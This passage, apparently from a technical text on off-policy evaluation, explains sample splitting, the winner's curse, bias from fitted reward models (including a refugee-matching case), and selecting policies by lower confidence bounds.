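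When the baseline is the logging policy, the estimated difference is simple:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i-1)\,r_i .$$

In the running example, its standard error is 0.0095, slightly less than the 0.00995 for the candidate alone, because both averages use the same visitors, so some of their noise cancels.

The choice matters more if the baseline is another policy that the team must also evaluate from the log. For two deterministic policies in the running example, only visits where they choose different actions contribute to the difference. The standard error of the difference is 0.0045 if they disagree on 10% of visits and 0.0134 if they disagree on 90%. In the 90% case, a team that treated the baseline's estimate as exact would base its margin on a standard error of 0.00995, and its risk of a false claim would be about 11% instead of the intended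 5%.

A fixed number is reasonable when it comes from a long record of the system in operation or from a contractual target. The team should then check that the number describes the same population and period as the log.

### What the error rate counts

Cho and colleagues define a procedure as safe if, for each decision, the probability that it replaces the baseline with a worse policy is at most a chosen level $\delta$. Replacing the baseline with an equally good policy doesn't count as an error under this definition, although the claim of an improvement would be false.

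The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false claim among all the tests in a family. If a team tests several candidates and keeps this rate below $\delta$, it can deploy any candidate that passes and the chance of a harmful choice stays below $\delta$, since a harmful choice requires at least one false pass. The team must also say which tests belong to the family, because the guarantee covers only those. If twenty separate decisions use independent logs and each has up to a 5% risk of error, the chance of at least one error can reach 64%.

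The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among those accepted. It can be much higher than the error rate of each test. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) analyzed 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments. They estimated that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were null effects, as were 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level.

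They attribute this mostly to the large share of truly null effects, about 70%. Out of 1,000 effects, 700 would be null, and 35 of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance. If half of the 300 real effects were also significant, 35 of the 185 significant results, or 19%, would be false positives.

Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for a company that adopts many small changes and can tolerate some useless ones. It gives weak protection to a team that will deploy a single policy. If ten candidates pass and one is a false discovery, only 10% of the discoveries are false, but the false one may well have the highest estimate, and the team would then deploy it.

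### Finite-sample or asymptotic guarantees

A finite-sample guarantee holds for a log of any size if its assumptions are met, such as a known upper limit on the weighted rewards, but it can be too cautious to be useful. An asymptotic guarantee holds in the limit as the log grows, so it is only approximate for a real log.

Cho and colleagues tried finite-sample and asymptotic tests on policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Two of their test problems were synthetic, and a third used data from a French experiment on job-search counselling. At least half of the candidate cutoffs were better than the baseline, but the finite-sample test detected none of them. By the formula in the paper's appendix, a cutoff in the French data would have needed an estimated gain of nearly 10 percentage points in re-employment to pass at the 5% level. In the synthetic problems, the new method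 with an asymptotic test and a reward model passed candidates more than twice as often as an asymptotic test based on importance weighting. In the French data, it passed them about 50% more often.

In another synthetic problem, the baseline was already the best policy. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain replaced it with a worse one over 80% of the time, while the asymptotic tests kept their error rates below the stated level. (The paper gives the sample size as 2,000 in one place and 12,000 in another.) These results are encouraging for data with good support, as in the synthetic problems, where each person had a 50% chance of treatment and so no importance weight exceeded 2. They give little assurance for a log where a few records have weights of 100 or 1,000, because the normal approximation can fail badly there.

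### Candidates, and what happens if none passes

Before scoring anything, the team should define the candidate set as every policy whose score could affect the choice, including all those that an automatic search tries. A policy dropped after a poor score still counts, because a good score would have kept it in. Policies that the team rules out beforehand for cost or legal reasons don't count.

The plan also needs a default action. Cho and colleagues' procedure keeps the baseline if no candidate passes, which can't count as an error because nothing has changed. By that standard, a test that never passes any candidate never makes an error, so the team should also write down the smallest improvement worth finding and check whether the log is large enough to detect it. If the engineers mean to revise the failed candidates and test them again on the same records, the team has to include this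 in the plan in advance, and the error rate has to cover those later attempts too.

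## Splitting the data between training, selection and testing

The most direct remedy for the winner's curse is to choose the policy on one part of the log and estimate its value on another. The portal's engineers could score their forty rules on 5,000 visits and evaluate the winner on the other 5,000. If all forty rules have a true click rate of 0.10, the winner's estimate averages 0.130 on the visits used to choose it and 0.100 on the rest.

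### Why untouched records give an unbiased estimate

Let $D_1$ be the records that the team uses to arrive at a policy $\hat\pi$, and $D_2$ the records it keeps aside. Before anyone opens the log, $\hat\pi$ is random because it depends on $D_1$. Given $D_1$, however, $\hat\pi$ is one fixed policy, and $D_2$ is a fresh sample that had no influence on it. The ordinary result for a fixed policy then applies:

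$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{D_2}(\hat\pi)\,\big|\,D_1\big]=V(\hat\pi).$$

Since this holds for every possible $D_1$, the error also averages to zero over all logs. Similarly, if the lower confidence bound computed from $D_2$ fails with probability at most $\delta$ for each fixed policy, it fails with probability at most $\delta$ for the policy obtained from $D_1$.

The team can use $D_1$ however it likes, and the number of policies it compares there does not affect the bound. But it may evaluate only one policy on $D_2$, and the records in $D_2$ must be independent of those in $D_1$. The estimator must also be unbiased for a fixed policy, which for importance weighting requires correct logging probabilities and full support. Bastani and colleagues regard importance weighting on a held-out test set as the gold standard when the logging policy chose actions at random with known probabilities.

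### Three parts instead of two

Two parts are enough for the portal if the engineers wrote their forty rules before seeing the log. If a learning algorithm produced the rules from the log, the team needs a third part for testing. If the team trains forty policies on the first part, compares them on the second and reports the winner's score from that comparison, the score is again the highest of forty noisy estimates, as in Saito and Nomura's search over 1,000 trials.

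Logged data are usually split into a training set for fitting policies, a selection set (often called the validation set) for comparing them, and a test set for evaluating the winner. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe such a split for advertising systems at Adobe. Their learning algorithm, fitted Q iteration, oscillates during training instead of improving steadily, so they score its successive versions on the selection set and keep the best. Every version scored this way belongs to the candidate set. They also restrict the selection and test sets to users whom a random policy had served, which is sensible because those sets need good support, while a policy can learn from almost any data.

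According to Bastani and colleagues, the most effective way to split the data for model-based evaluation uses four samples: one to fit a model for choosing the policy, one to optimize the policy, one to fit a second model for evaluation, and one to evaluate. If the log is small, each part has little data. In two of the test problems in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), a three-way split of 35 episodes leaves 11 or 12 in each part.

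### Dividing by visitor, trajectory or date

The records in different parts must be independent, so individual visits cannot be assigned to parts at random if the same people keep coming back. Suppose 1,000 visitors come to the portal ten times each. Each visitor clicks only on one favourite topic out of ten, and the favourites are spread evenly across the topics. No policy can average more than a 10% click rate on visitors who are not in its training data.

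If the team puts five of each visitor's visits in the training set and five in the test set, a policy that recognizes visitors will have learned the favourite topic of 41% of them. It shows those visitors their favourite and guesses for the rest, which gives it a click rate of about 47% in the test set. That estimate would be right if the portal served only these 1,000 people in future, but for new visitors it is almost five times the true rate.

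Theocharous and colleagues treat the user as the independent unit, so each of their three sets consists of complete user trajectories, and no user appears in more than one set. A team that splits its data this way should also compute standard errors from one total per user, because treating a user's visits as independent usually makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

When conditions change over time, the data should be split by date. Theocharous and colleagues note that trends and seasonality are always present in marketing. If a news story was popular for one week, a random split puts visits from that week in every part, and a policy that learned to promote the story scores well in the test. By the time the portal deploys the policy, visitors have lost interest in the story. Training on the earliest records and testing on the latest would expose this weakness. The test then estimates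 the policy's value in the latest period, which is usually closer to the future value the team wants to know, though not the same. The team also needs a rule for visitors who appear both before and after the cut-off date, such as leaving them out of the test set if the policy is meant for new visitors.

### Reward models and logging probabilities

The team can fit the doubly robust estimator's reward model on the training set, so that both the model and the policy are fixed before the test. The team can also cross-fit the model on the test set, fitting it on each half and applying it to the other. This is harmless because the policy under evaluation stays the same throughout.

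Estimated logging probabilities are more dangerous. Suppose the system took an action with probability 0.10, but a model fitted to the log estimates 0.08. Each record with that action gets a weight of 12.5 instead of 10, so the action looks 25% better than it is. A learning algorithm will favour such actions. If the team uses the same model in all three parts, the test shows the same false gain. Fitting a new model for the test helps if the error was noise, but not if the model always misses the same pattern.

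### Rare rewards

A random split can leave either training or evaluation with none of the few records that matter. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) construct an example with 200 episodes in which a random logging policy produces 64 possible trajectories with equal probability. Only one of the 64 earns a high reward, so about three episodes in the log follow it. The learner needs at least one of them to find the best policy, and the evaluator needs at least one to recognize it. With a 50/50 split, all three land on the same side 24.6% of the time, and the team then picks a poor policy. By the same calculation, an 80/20 split fails about 52% of the time.

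Dividing the rewarded episodes evenly between the parts can undo the purpose of splitting. In the running example, suppose the team balances the two halves so that each action has the same number of rewarded records in both. A policy that always picks the same action then gets the same estimate in each half, so the test half reproduces any luck that helped the policy get selected. The team can more safely balance on variables that were fixed before the reward. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, suggest balancing the proportions of treated and untreated people.

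Long trajectories worsen the problem of small test sets, since a log with many steps may contain few trajectories. Nie and colleagues point out that in the extreme case of a test set with one trajectory, the weighted importance sampling estimate equals that trajectory's return whatever policy the team is evaluating, because the trajectory's weight cancels.

### How much to give each part

Moving records from the test set to the selection set makes the engineers more likely to choose a good rule but less able to show that it is good. For example, suppose one of the portal's forty rules has a true click rate of 0.12 and the other 39 have 0.10. The estimates are independent, and the noise per record is the same as before. The engineers pick the rule with the highest estimate in the selection set, then check whether its 95% lower bound in the test set is above 0.10.

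| Selection / test records | Standard error in selection | Chance of choosing the best rule | Standard error in test | Chance that the best rule passes, if chosen | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 / 8,000 | 0.022 | 13% | 0.011 | 56% | 7% |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 0.014 | 26% | 0.014 | 41% | 11% |
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 0.011 | 38% | 0.022 | 23% | 9% |

If the engineers used all 10,000 records for selection, they would find the best rule 45% of the time but have no records left to test it. The equal split does best here, though 11% is low for 10,000 visits. When there are fewer candidates, or they are easier to tell apart, selection needs less data and more can go to the test set. High-confidence policy improvement, for example, reserves most of the log for its safety test.

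Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a formula for splitting the log in a related problem, choosing the best estimator for a single policy. They compute each estimator on one part of the log and compare the result with an unbiased estimate from the other part. Each part's share of the records is proportional to the per-record variance of the estimator used there. This split makes the variances of the two estimates equal, although they present it as minimizing the sum. Shares proportional to the per-record standard deviations would minimize the sum.

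### Repeated splits

A single split wastes data and depends on chance, so many analysts split repeatedly and average the results. Nie and colleagues apply this to offline reinforcement learning, the training of policies for sequential decisions from logged data. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Divide the trajectories at random into two halves, and repeat this $K$ times.
2. For each combination of algorithm and settings, train a policy on the first half of each split and estimate its value on the second.
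3. Average the $K$ estimates for each combination and pick the combination with the highest average.
4. Train a new policy with that combination on the whole log, and deploy it.

They tested the pipeline on simulators for treating sepsis, tutoring children and controlling robots, with up to 540 combinations per task. The simulators let them measure the true return of each deployed policy. They compared the pipeline with ordinary cross-validation, which cuts the log into two or five separate folds and uses each fold once for evaluation. The table gives average true returns, which are comparable only within a row.

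| Task | Two folds | Five folds | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, some patient data hidden, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Sepsis, all patient data visible, 200 patients | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Tutoring, 200 students | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Two robot arms moving an object | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
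| Hopping robot, mixed-quality data | 2,530 | 2,530 | 3,481 | 3,658 | 3,658 |
| Hopping robot, medium-quality data | 1,228 | 1,305 | 1,297 | 1,305 | 1,393 |

Using five random splits did best or tied for best among the splitting methods in every row, but its advantage ranged from large to none. In the sepsis task with hidden data, a single split chose almost evenly among good and bad candidates over 500 simulations. The gap between one split and five shrank as the number of patients grew from 200 to 5,000.

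The choice of estimator mattered at least as much as the number of splits. The pipeline scored 6.75 with weighted importance sampling (first row) and 4.47 with a version of importance sampling that caps large weights. Eight versions of fitted Q-evaluation, a model-based method, gave results from −75.54 to 2.84. This method assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which is false when some patient data are hidden. Cief and colleagues discuss the pipeline as related work but don't test it. They report that cross-validation fails in their problem if the analyst ignores the choice of validation estimator and the sizes of the parts.

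Repeated splitting also can't add trajectories that the log lacks. In the example with 64 trajectories, Nie and colleagues prove that averaging over enough splits finds the best policy when the log contains three good trajectories. But about 18% of logs in this example contain one good trajectory or none, and a single trajectory can't be on both sides of a split.

### What the average estimates

For a given algorithm $A$, the average score over repeated splits is

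$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\hat V\big(A(D_k^{\text{train}});\,D_k^{\text{test}}\big).$$

With an unbiased estimator, its expected value is the average value of the policies that $A$ produces from half a log. This describes a training procedure, but the team deploys a specific policy trained on all the data, and no untouched records remain to evaluate it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't produce an accurate estimate for the deployed policy. Retraining on the full log generally improved the policies in their experiments, so the team has to choose between a policy that is probably better and one it has tested.

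Cross-fitting has the same limitation when the two halves of the data produce different policies, unless the team randomly picks one of the two policies for each visitor.

Averaging over splits doesn't remove the winner's curse either. If the forty rules are fixed in advance, averaging a rule's estimates over many random halves gives nearly its estimate on the full log. When every true value is 0.10, the highest of these averages is about 0.122, the same as without splitting. When the algorithms are trained, each score comes from records outside the training half, but the team still picks the highest of many scores computed from the same log.

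### Medians over many splits

Chernozhukov and colleagues developed a way to combine confidence intervals from many splits when studying which people benefit most from a treatment in a randomized experiment. On each split, they train a prediction model on one part of the data and use the other part to compute an interval for some feature of the treatment effects, treating the model as fixed. They then report the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits.

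The proof for lower bounds is short if every split has the same target, such as the value of one policy that wins on all of them. Suppose each split's bound fails with probability at most $\alpha$. The median bound can fail only if at least half of the individual bounds fail. The expected share of failures is at most $\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality

$$\Pr(\text{at least half fail})\le\frac{\alpha}{1/2}=2\alpha .$$

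Markov's inequality doesn't require the splits to be independent, which is essential because they all reuse the same log. However, the guaranteed limit on the error rate is twice that of a single split, so a 95% bound needs a 97.5% bound on each split. In the running example, with test sets of 5,000 records, this increases the margin below the estimate from 0.023 to 0.028.

The guarantee becomes hard to interpret when different splits yield different policies. Suppose 60% of splits yield a policy worth 0.12 and 40% yield one worth 0.10. With a very large log, the bound from each split is close to the true value of the policy selected in that split, so the median bound is close to 0.12. If a team deploys the second policy, that bound is well above the policy's true value.

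Taking the median over many splits protects against a lucky split. In *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"* (2025), Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues simulated experiments with 1,000 participants and no treatment effect, and estimated the difference in effect between two groups. They imitated a researcher who tries five random seeds and keeps the most favourable result. A cross-fitting method based on a single split then overestimated the difference by 0.14 on average, while the median of 100 splits overestimated it by 0.03. Both methods still kept their false positive rates below 2%, against a nominal 5%.

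In a second simulation, a standard form of cross-fitting on one split had a false positive rate of 8.4%. Taking medians over 100 splits reduced this to 0.8%. For a simple split into training and test parts, taking medians lowered the false positive rate from 5.1% to zero, but also lowered the chance of detecting a real effect from 45% to 41%.

### Common leaks

Analysts can invalidate a good split without noticing. The most familiar way is to use the test set twice. If the first candidate fails and the team revises it in response, the new candidate depends on the test set, so the independence argument no longer applies.

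Drawing a new split after a failure has a similar effect. In the running example, if a team tests on a random half of the log whether a single fixed policy worth 0.10 is better than 0.10, the policy passes by luck 5% of the time. If the team draws up to ten splits and stops when the policy passes, the chance rises to about 25%. Choosing the random seed in advance prevents this, but Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that the one split it produces may be unusual.

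Preparing the data can also leak information from the test set. Theocharous and colleagues choose the input features for their simpler, short-term policies on the training set alone, because choosing them by their correlation with reward in the whole log would let the test rewards influence the policy. Test rewards also leak in if the team removes "outlier" trajectories or chooses a limit for large weights after seeing how each option changes the test estimate. Rescaling a feature by its average over the whole log uses no rewards and usually does little harm, but the team can just as easily compute that average from the training set.

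## Why splitting does not rescue evaluation by a fitted outcome model

Splitting works only with an estimator that is unbiased for any fixed policy. Model-based evaluation, which averages the predictions of a fitted reward model, is generally biased because the model can be wrong in the same direction every time the analyst fits it. These errors can remain even with a four-way split that uses separate models to choose and evaluate the policy.

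### Errors that two models share

Suppose a team fits a reward model $\hat r_1$ on one half of the log and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ that takes the action with the highest prediction. It then fits a second model $\hat r_2$ in the same way on the other half. Each prediction has three parts:

$$\hat r_j(x,a)=r(x,a)+e(x,a)+\eta_j(x,a).$$

Here $r$ is the true expected reward and $e$ is the systematic error, meaning the average error over all logs of that size. The remaining noise $\eta_j$ averages to zero. The policy favours actions for which $e$ and $\eta_1$ are high. The noise in the second model is independent of that choice and averages out, but both models share the systematic error. The second model therefore overestimates the policy by

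$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_2(x,\hat\pi(x))-r(x,\hat\pi(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[e(x,\hat\pi(x))\big].$$

Two common causes of systematic error are misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters matches the truth, and regularization, which pulls the parameters towards zero to keep predictions stable.

Bastani and colleagues surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers, 53 of which used model-based evaluation, and found four common justifications for it. These are that the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated (outcomes predicted at 30% happen about 30% of the time), that the logging policy assigned actions at random, that the model is correctly specified, and that the analyst split the sample. They answer with two constructed examples.

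### A model with the wrong shape

In the first example, the action is a number $t$ between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The outcome has no noise. It rises in a straight line to $y_{\max}$ at $t_0$, then falls to zero at $t=1$:

$$f^*(t)=\begin{cases} y_{\max}\,t/t_0 & t\le t_0\\ y_{\max}\,(1-t)/(1-t_0) & t>t_0.\end{cases}$$

The log contains unlimited data with doses drawn uniformly at random, and the analyst fits a line through the origin, $\hat f(t)=\hat\beta t$. Least squares gives

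$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[t f^*(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

The fitted line always rises, so the policy picks $t=1$. The predicted outcome there is $(1+t_0)y_{\max}/2$ but the true outcome is zero, so the bias equals the full prediction. Refitting the line on separate data leaves this bias unchanged, because with unlimited data every split gives the same line.

With $t_0=0.99$ and $y_{\max}=1$, the model predicts an outcome of 0.995 for a dose that does nothing. Yet its mean squared error on the log is 0.0033, and it explains 96% of the variance in outcomes. An ordinary calibration chart would also look reassuring. Among the tenth of records with the highest predictions, the average prediction is 0.945 and the average outcome is 0.909. The model fails in the top 1% of doses, where the policy operates. An analyst who looked at records with doses above 0.995 would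 find an average outcome of 0.25, so the log contains the evidence against the policy.

### A model that spreads an effect over two coefficients

The second example is correctly specified. Each refugee has one characteristic $x$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and goes to city A ($t=0$) or city B ($t=1$). The outcome is $y=bx$ plus noise, with $b>0$. The city makes no difference, so every policy has a value of zero. The analyst fits

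$$\hat y=\beta_1 t+\beta_2 x+\beta_3\,tx,$$

which includes the truth, $\beta=(0,b,0)$. The interaction term $tx$ lets the effect of the city depend on the person.

The logging policy assigned people at random but sent almost everyone to B. In nearly every record $t=1$, so $x$ and $tx$ are the same number. The log therefore determines the sum $\beta_2+\beta_3=b$ well but says little about the two coefficients separately. Ridge regression, which adds the penalty $\lambda(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+\beta_3^2)$ to the squared error, settles the matter by dividing $b$ about equally, since two coefficients of $b/2$ have a smaller sum of squares than one of $b$. The fitted model wrongly implies that B is good for people with positive $x$ and bad for the rest. The policy sends people to B when $x\ge0$ and to A otherwise, and the model predicts a value of

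$$\frac b2\,\mathbb{E}\big[x\,\mathbf 1(x\ge0)\big]=\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.20\,b .$$

A second model fitted to independent data divides $b$ in the same way and confirms the false gain.

With 10,000 records, 1% of them in city A, and $\lambda=0.1$, the two coefficients are about $0.50b$ and $0.45b$. The false gain is $0.18b$, but the imperfect fit adds only about $0.0045b^2$ to the mean squared error. A weaker penalty of $\lambda=0.001$ would reduce the false gain to $0.03b$.

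| Usual justification | Wrong shape | Regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, stable and calibrated | Yes | Yes, in a large log |
| Random assignment | Yes | Yes |
| Correctly specified model | No | Yes |
| Sample splitting | Yes | Yes |

The second result depends on a special arrangement in which the share of people sent to A shrinks as the log grows, so the log never becomes informative enough about that city. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that without this arrangement, the curse disappears in the limit if the model is correctly specified. Their finite-sample formula is so loose that, at 95% confidence, it guarantees a positive bias only for logs of more than about ten million records. The example proves that the four justifications together aren't sufficient, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is in an ordinary application.

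### Refugee matching with no gain to find

Resettlement agencies decide where newly arrived refugees will live. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and coauthors proposed an algorithm for this in *Science*. It predicts each refugee's chance of employment in every location, then assigns people to maximize total predicted employment within each location's capacity. Narges Ahani and coauthors published a similar system in 2021. Both groups estimated the gain in employment with the same model they had used to choose the assignments.

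Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem, matched to the published characteristics of the American data. It has 43 locations, and it assigns past refugees to them at random in the observed proportions. The chance of employment for a person with characteristics $X$ in location $T$ is

$$f(X,T)=\tfrac12 f_X(X)+\tfrac12 f_L(T).$$

Some people are easier to employ and some locations have more jobs, but no person gains more than another from a particular location. When every location is full, moving people around changes who finds work but not the expected number of people employed, so no assignment policy can beat random assignment.

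They trained three models on data from 33,000 refugees, then used each model to optimize the assignment of 250 new groups of 1,000 refugees. One was a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Another was a set of honest random forests, which use separate records to build each tree and to compute its predictions. The last was a set of gradient-boosted trees, as in the 2018 study. All three predicted well and were well calibrated on test data.

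Model-based evaluation still produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range in the published work. The bias was extreme for boosted trees and moderate for the other two, although the order changed under other simulation settings.

Ahani and coauthors had also checked their gains with models fitted to bootstrap resamples of the training data. In the simulation, this check left the LASSO's bias as large as before and reduced the boosted trees' bias, though it remained large. It removed most of the bias for honest forests, but in other versions of the simulation those forests produced sizable errors in both directions. Resamples of one training set overlap heavily, so this doesn't test a split into independent halves, and the case against splitting rests on the two constructed examples.

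The simulation shows that this method of evaluation reports a large gain when there is none, so a reported gain of that size is weak evidence by itself. But the simulation can't show that the published gains are false.

### Why analysts use models anyway

Importance weighting would have avoided the bias, but its estimate would have been very noisy. If the 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where the new policy sends them, and each would have a weight of 43. At an employment rate of 34%, the importance-weighted estimate would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error would be 24 points, which is larger than the false gain of about 20 points (60% of 34%).

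Bastani and colleagues consider logs of medium size the most dangerous. Models fitted to a small log are visibly unstable, and importance weighting is precise when the log is large. With a medium-sized log, the models look trustworthy, but the unbiased importance-weighted estimate is too noisy to reveal their errors. They conclude that analysts shouldn't evaluate policies by filling in missing outcomes with a model, even one that scores well on the usual checks.

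A doubly robust estimate removes the bias from shared model error, provided the logging probabilities are correct and the analyst fits the model on separate data. But its correction to the model still depends on the few records in which the logged action matches the policy's choice. In the two-city example with $b=1$, noise of variance 1 and 10,000 records, the false gain is 0.18. The standard error is 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.08 for the doubly robust estimate, so neither method would reliably reveal that the gain is false.

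### The reply from the refugee-matching researchers

Several of the researchers behind the 2018 study have since evaluated its assignments without relying on the model alone. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used the original data, predictions and assignments, then repeated the evaluation with new models on all assignments from 2016. They argue that past assignments were close to random, and they take the logging probabilities from each location's historical share of refugees.

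The table gives gains in percentage points over the actual employment rates, which were about 34%, with 95% intervals in brackets. The weighted estimate uses weighted importance sampling. The local doubly robust estimate replaces each logging probability with the share of people recommended for a location who had actually gone there. Pooling merges the locations that received less than 1% of refugees, which limits the largest weights.

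| Data | Model-based | Weighted | Doubly robust | Local doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) |
| Original study, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |
| All of 2016 | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| All of 2016, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |

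Six further set-ups estimated the logging probabilities from refugees' characteristics or assigned people one at a time as they arrived. Across all ten set-ups, every weighted and doubly robust estimate was positive, and in seven the model-based estimate was lower than the ordinary doubly robust estimate. This is evidence against a large, consistent overestimate, but the ten set-ups reuse much of the same data, and six of the thirty intervals include zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The first row does not support so strong a conclusion, because its doubly robust estimate has a standard error of about 7 points and would not reliably detect an overestimate of 5.

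They also suggest why their models may not have shown the bias. Regularization can flatten predictions, so that a model finds a good assignment but understates how good it is. The new models are Bayesian, and with a reasonable prior their predictions remain correct on average after selection.

Regularization can thus push the estimate up or down, depending on what the penalty shrinks. In the two-city example, penalizing only the interaction would assign the whole effect to $x$ and eliminate the false gain. The equal penalty also shrinks the common effect, and part of that effect reappears as a difference between cities. Regularization does not guarantee cautious estimates from boosted trees either, since they had an extreme upward bias in the simulation.

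A randomized trial avoids the dispute about models and weights. Switzerland has been testing the researchers' matching tool, GeoMatch, this way since 2020, according to Stanford University. About half of the asylum seekers in the pilot receive a recommendation aimed at employment after three years, and the rest go through the usual process.

### Sequences of decisions

The proofs and the refugee simulation concern one decision per person. For sequences, a common model-based method is fitted Q-evaluation. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, by repeated regression. Each round fits a new $Q$ to the targets

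$$r+\gamma\,Q_k\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

where $Q_k$ is the previous estimate, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The estimated value is the average of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over starting states. Some analysts instead fit a simulator that predicts rewards and next states, and run the policy in it.

In a single-step episode, fitted Q-evaluation is a regression of reward on context and action, and a simulator only has to predict the reward. The two constructed examples therefore apply directly to both methods, so splitting the log can't guarantee an unbiased estimate from either.

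The following argument about longer episodes is an inference. In fitted Q-evaluation, each regression's targets include the previous regression's predictions for the actions that the policy takes, so overpredictions for those actions carry back to earlier steps in the episode. If every regression overpredicts by 0.001 at those actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the errors add up to $0.001/(1-0.99)=0.1$. A policy trained in a simulator may steer towards states that are rare in the log, where a second simulator with the same inputs and structure could make the same mistakes. Errors at different steps could cancel, so the argument doesn't establish how large the bias usually is. An unbiased check is harder to obtain for longer episodes than for single decisions, because importance weights multiply across steps.

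## Choosing a candidate by its lower bound instead of its estimate

Importance weighting avoids the errors that fitted models share, but picking the highest importance-weighted estimate favours policies with noisy estimates. Pessimistic selection subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before comparing them. With margins $u_1,\dots,u_m$ for the $m$ candidates, it picks

$$\tilde\pi=\arg\max_{j}\big\{\hat V(\pi_j)-u_j\big\}.$$

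The score is usually a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin for uncertainty. If every candidate has the same margin, the one with the highest estimate is still chosen, so the method matters only when the log contains more information about some candidates than about others.

### A limit on the regret

Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's estimate is within its own margin of the true value. Let $\pi_*$ again be the best candidate. In any log where the margins hold,

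$$V(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\tilde\pi)-u(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi_*)-u(\pi_*)\;\ge\;V(\pi_*)-2u(\pi_*).$$

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because $\tilde\pi$ has the highest score. The regret is therefore at most $2u(\pi_*)$, the width of the interval around the best policy's estimate. This limit doesn't depend directly on the other candidates' margins. Adding many poorly supported policies to the set raises it only because the margins must then cover more candidates.

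For the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimate, the same argument limits the regret to $u(\pi_*)+u(\hat\pi)$, and $\hat\pi$ may be the noisiest candidate. Suppose ten policies have a standard error of 0.01, an eleventh has 0.032, and the best policy is one of the ten. Margins that cover all eleven at 95% are about 0.028 for each of the ten and 0.090 for the eleventh. Selecting by lower bound then guarantees a regret of at most 0.057, while selecting by estimate guarantees at most 0.118.

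### A noisy candidate that loses on its bound

In a variant of the running example, policy A has a true click rate of 0.12 and favours actions that the logging system chose with probability 0.10. Policy B has a true click rate of 0.10 and favours actions that the system chose with probability 0.01. In one log, B matches 15 rewarded records by chance instead of the expected 10.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
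|---|---|---|
| Weight of a matching record | 10 | 100 |
| Rewarded matches | 120 | 15 |
| Estimate | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| Standard error, computed from the log | 0.011 | 0.039 |
| Ordinary 95% lower bound | 0.102 | 0.086 |
| 95% lower bounds that hold for both policies at once | 0.099 | 0.074 |

B has the highest estimate, but A has the highest lower bound. Over repeated logs, choosing by estimate picks B about 27% of the time, compared with about 3% when choosing by the ordinary bound.

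An ordinary 95% lower bound no longer holds at 95% once it has been used to pick the winner, though teams often report it as if it did. Ranking by lower bound favours bounds that are too high, just as ranking by estimate favours estimates that are too high. If forty rules are equally good and equally noisy, both rankings pick the same rule, and its ordinary bound is too high in 87% of logs. The winner's bound keeps its stated level only if the margins cover all candidates at once or the team recomputes it on fresh records. In the table, A's ordinary bound is above the current system's click rate of 0.10, but its simultaneous bound is just below it.

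### Penalizing variance

An early method of this kind came from Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. Their aim was to learn a policy from a log, so the candidates are all the policies in a class $\Pi$. They estimate each value by importance weighting with capped weights. As *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) summarizes it, their bound has the following form, here rewritten for values instead of losses and without constants:

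$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V_{\mathrm{cap}}(\pi)-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)\,\mathcal C(\Pi)}{n}}+\frac{\mathcal C(\Pi)}{n}\right).$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the weighted rewards and $\mathcal C(\Pi)$ measures how rich the class is. Since $\mathcal C(\Pi)$ is the same for every policy, the learning algorithm, POEM, maximizes a simpler score:

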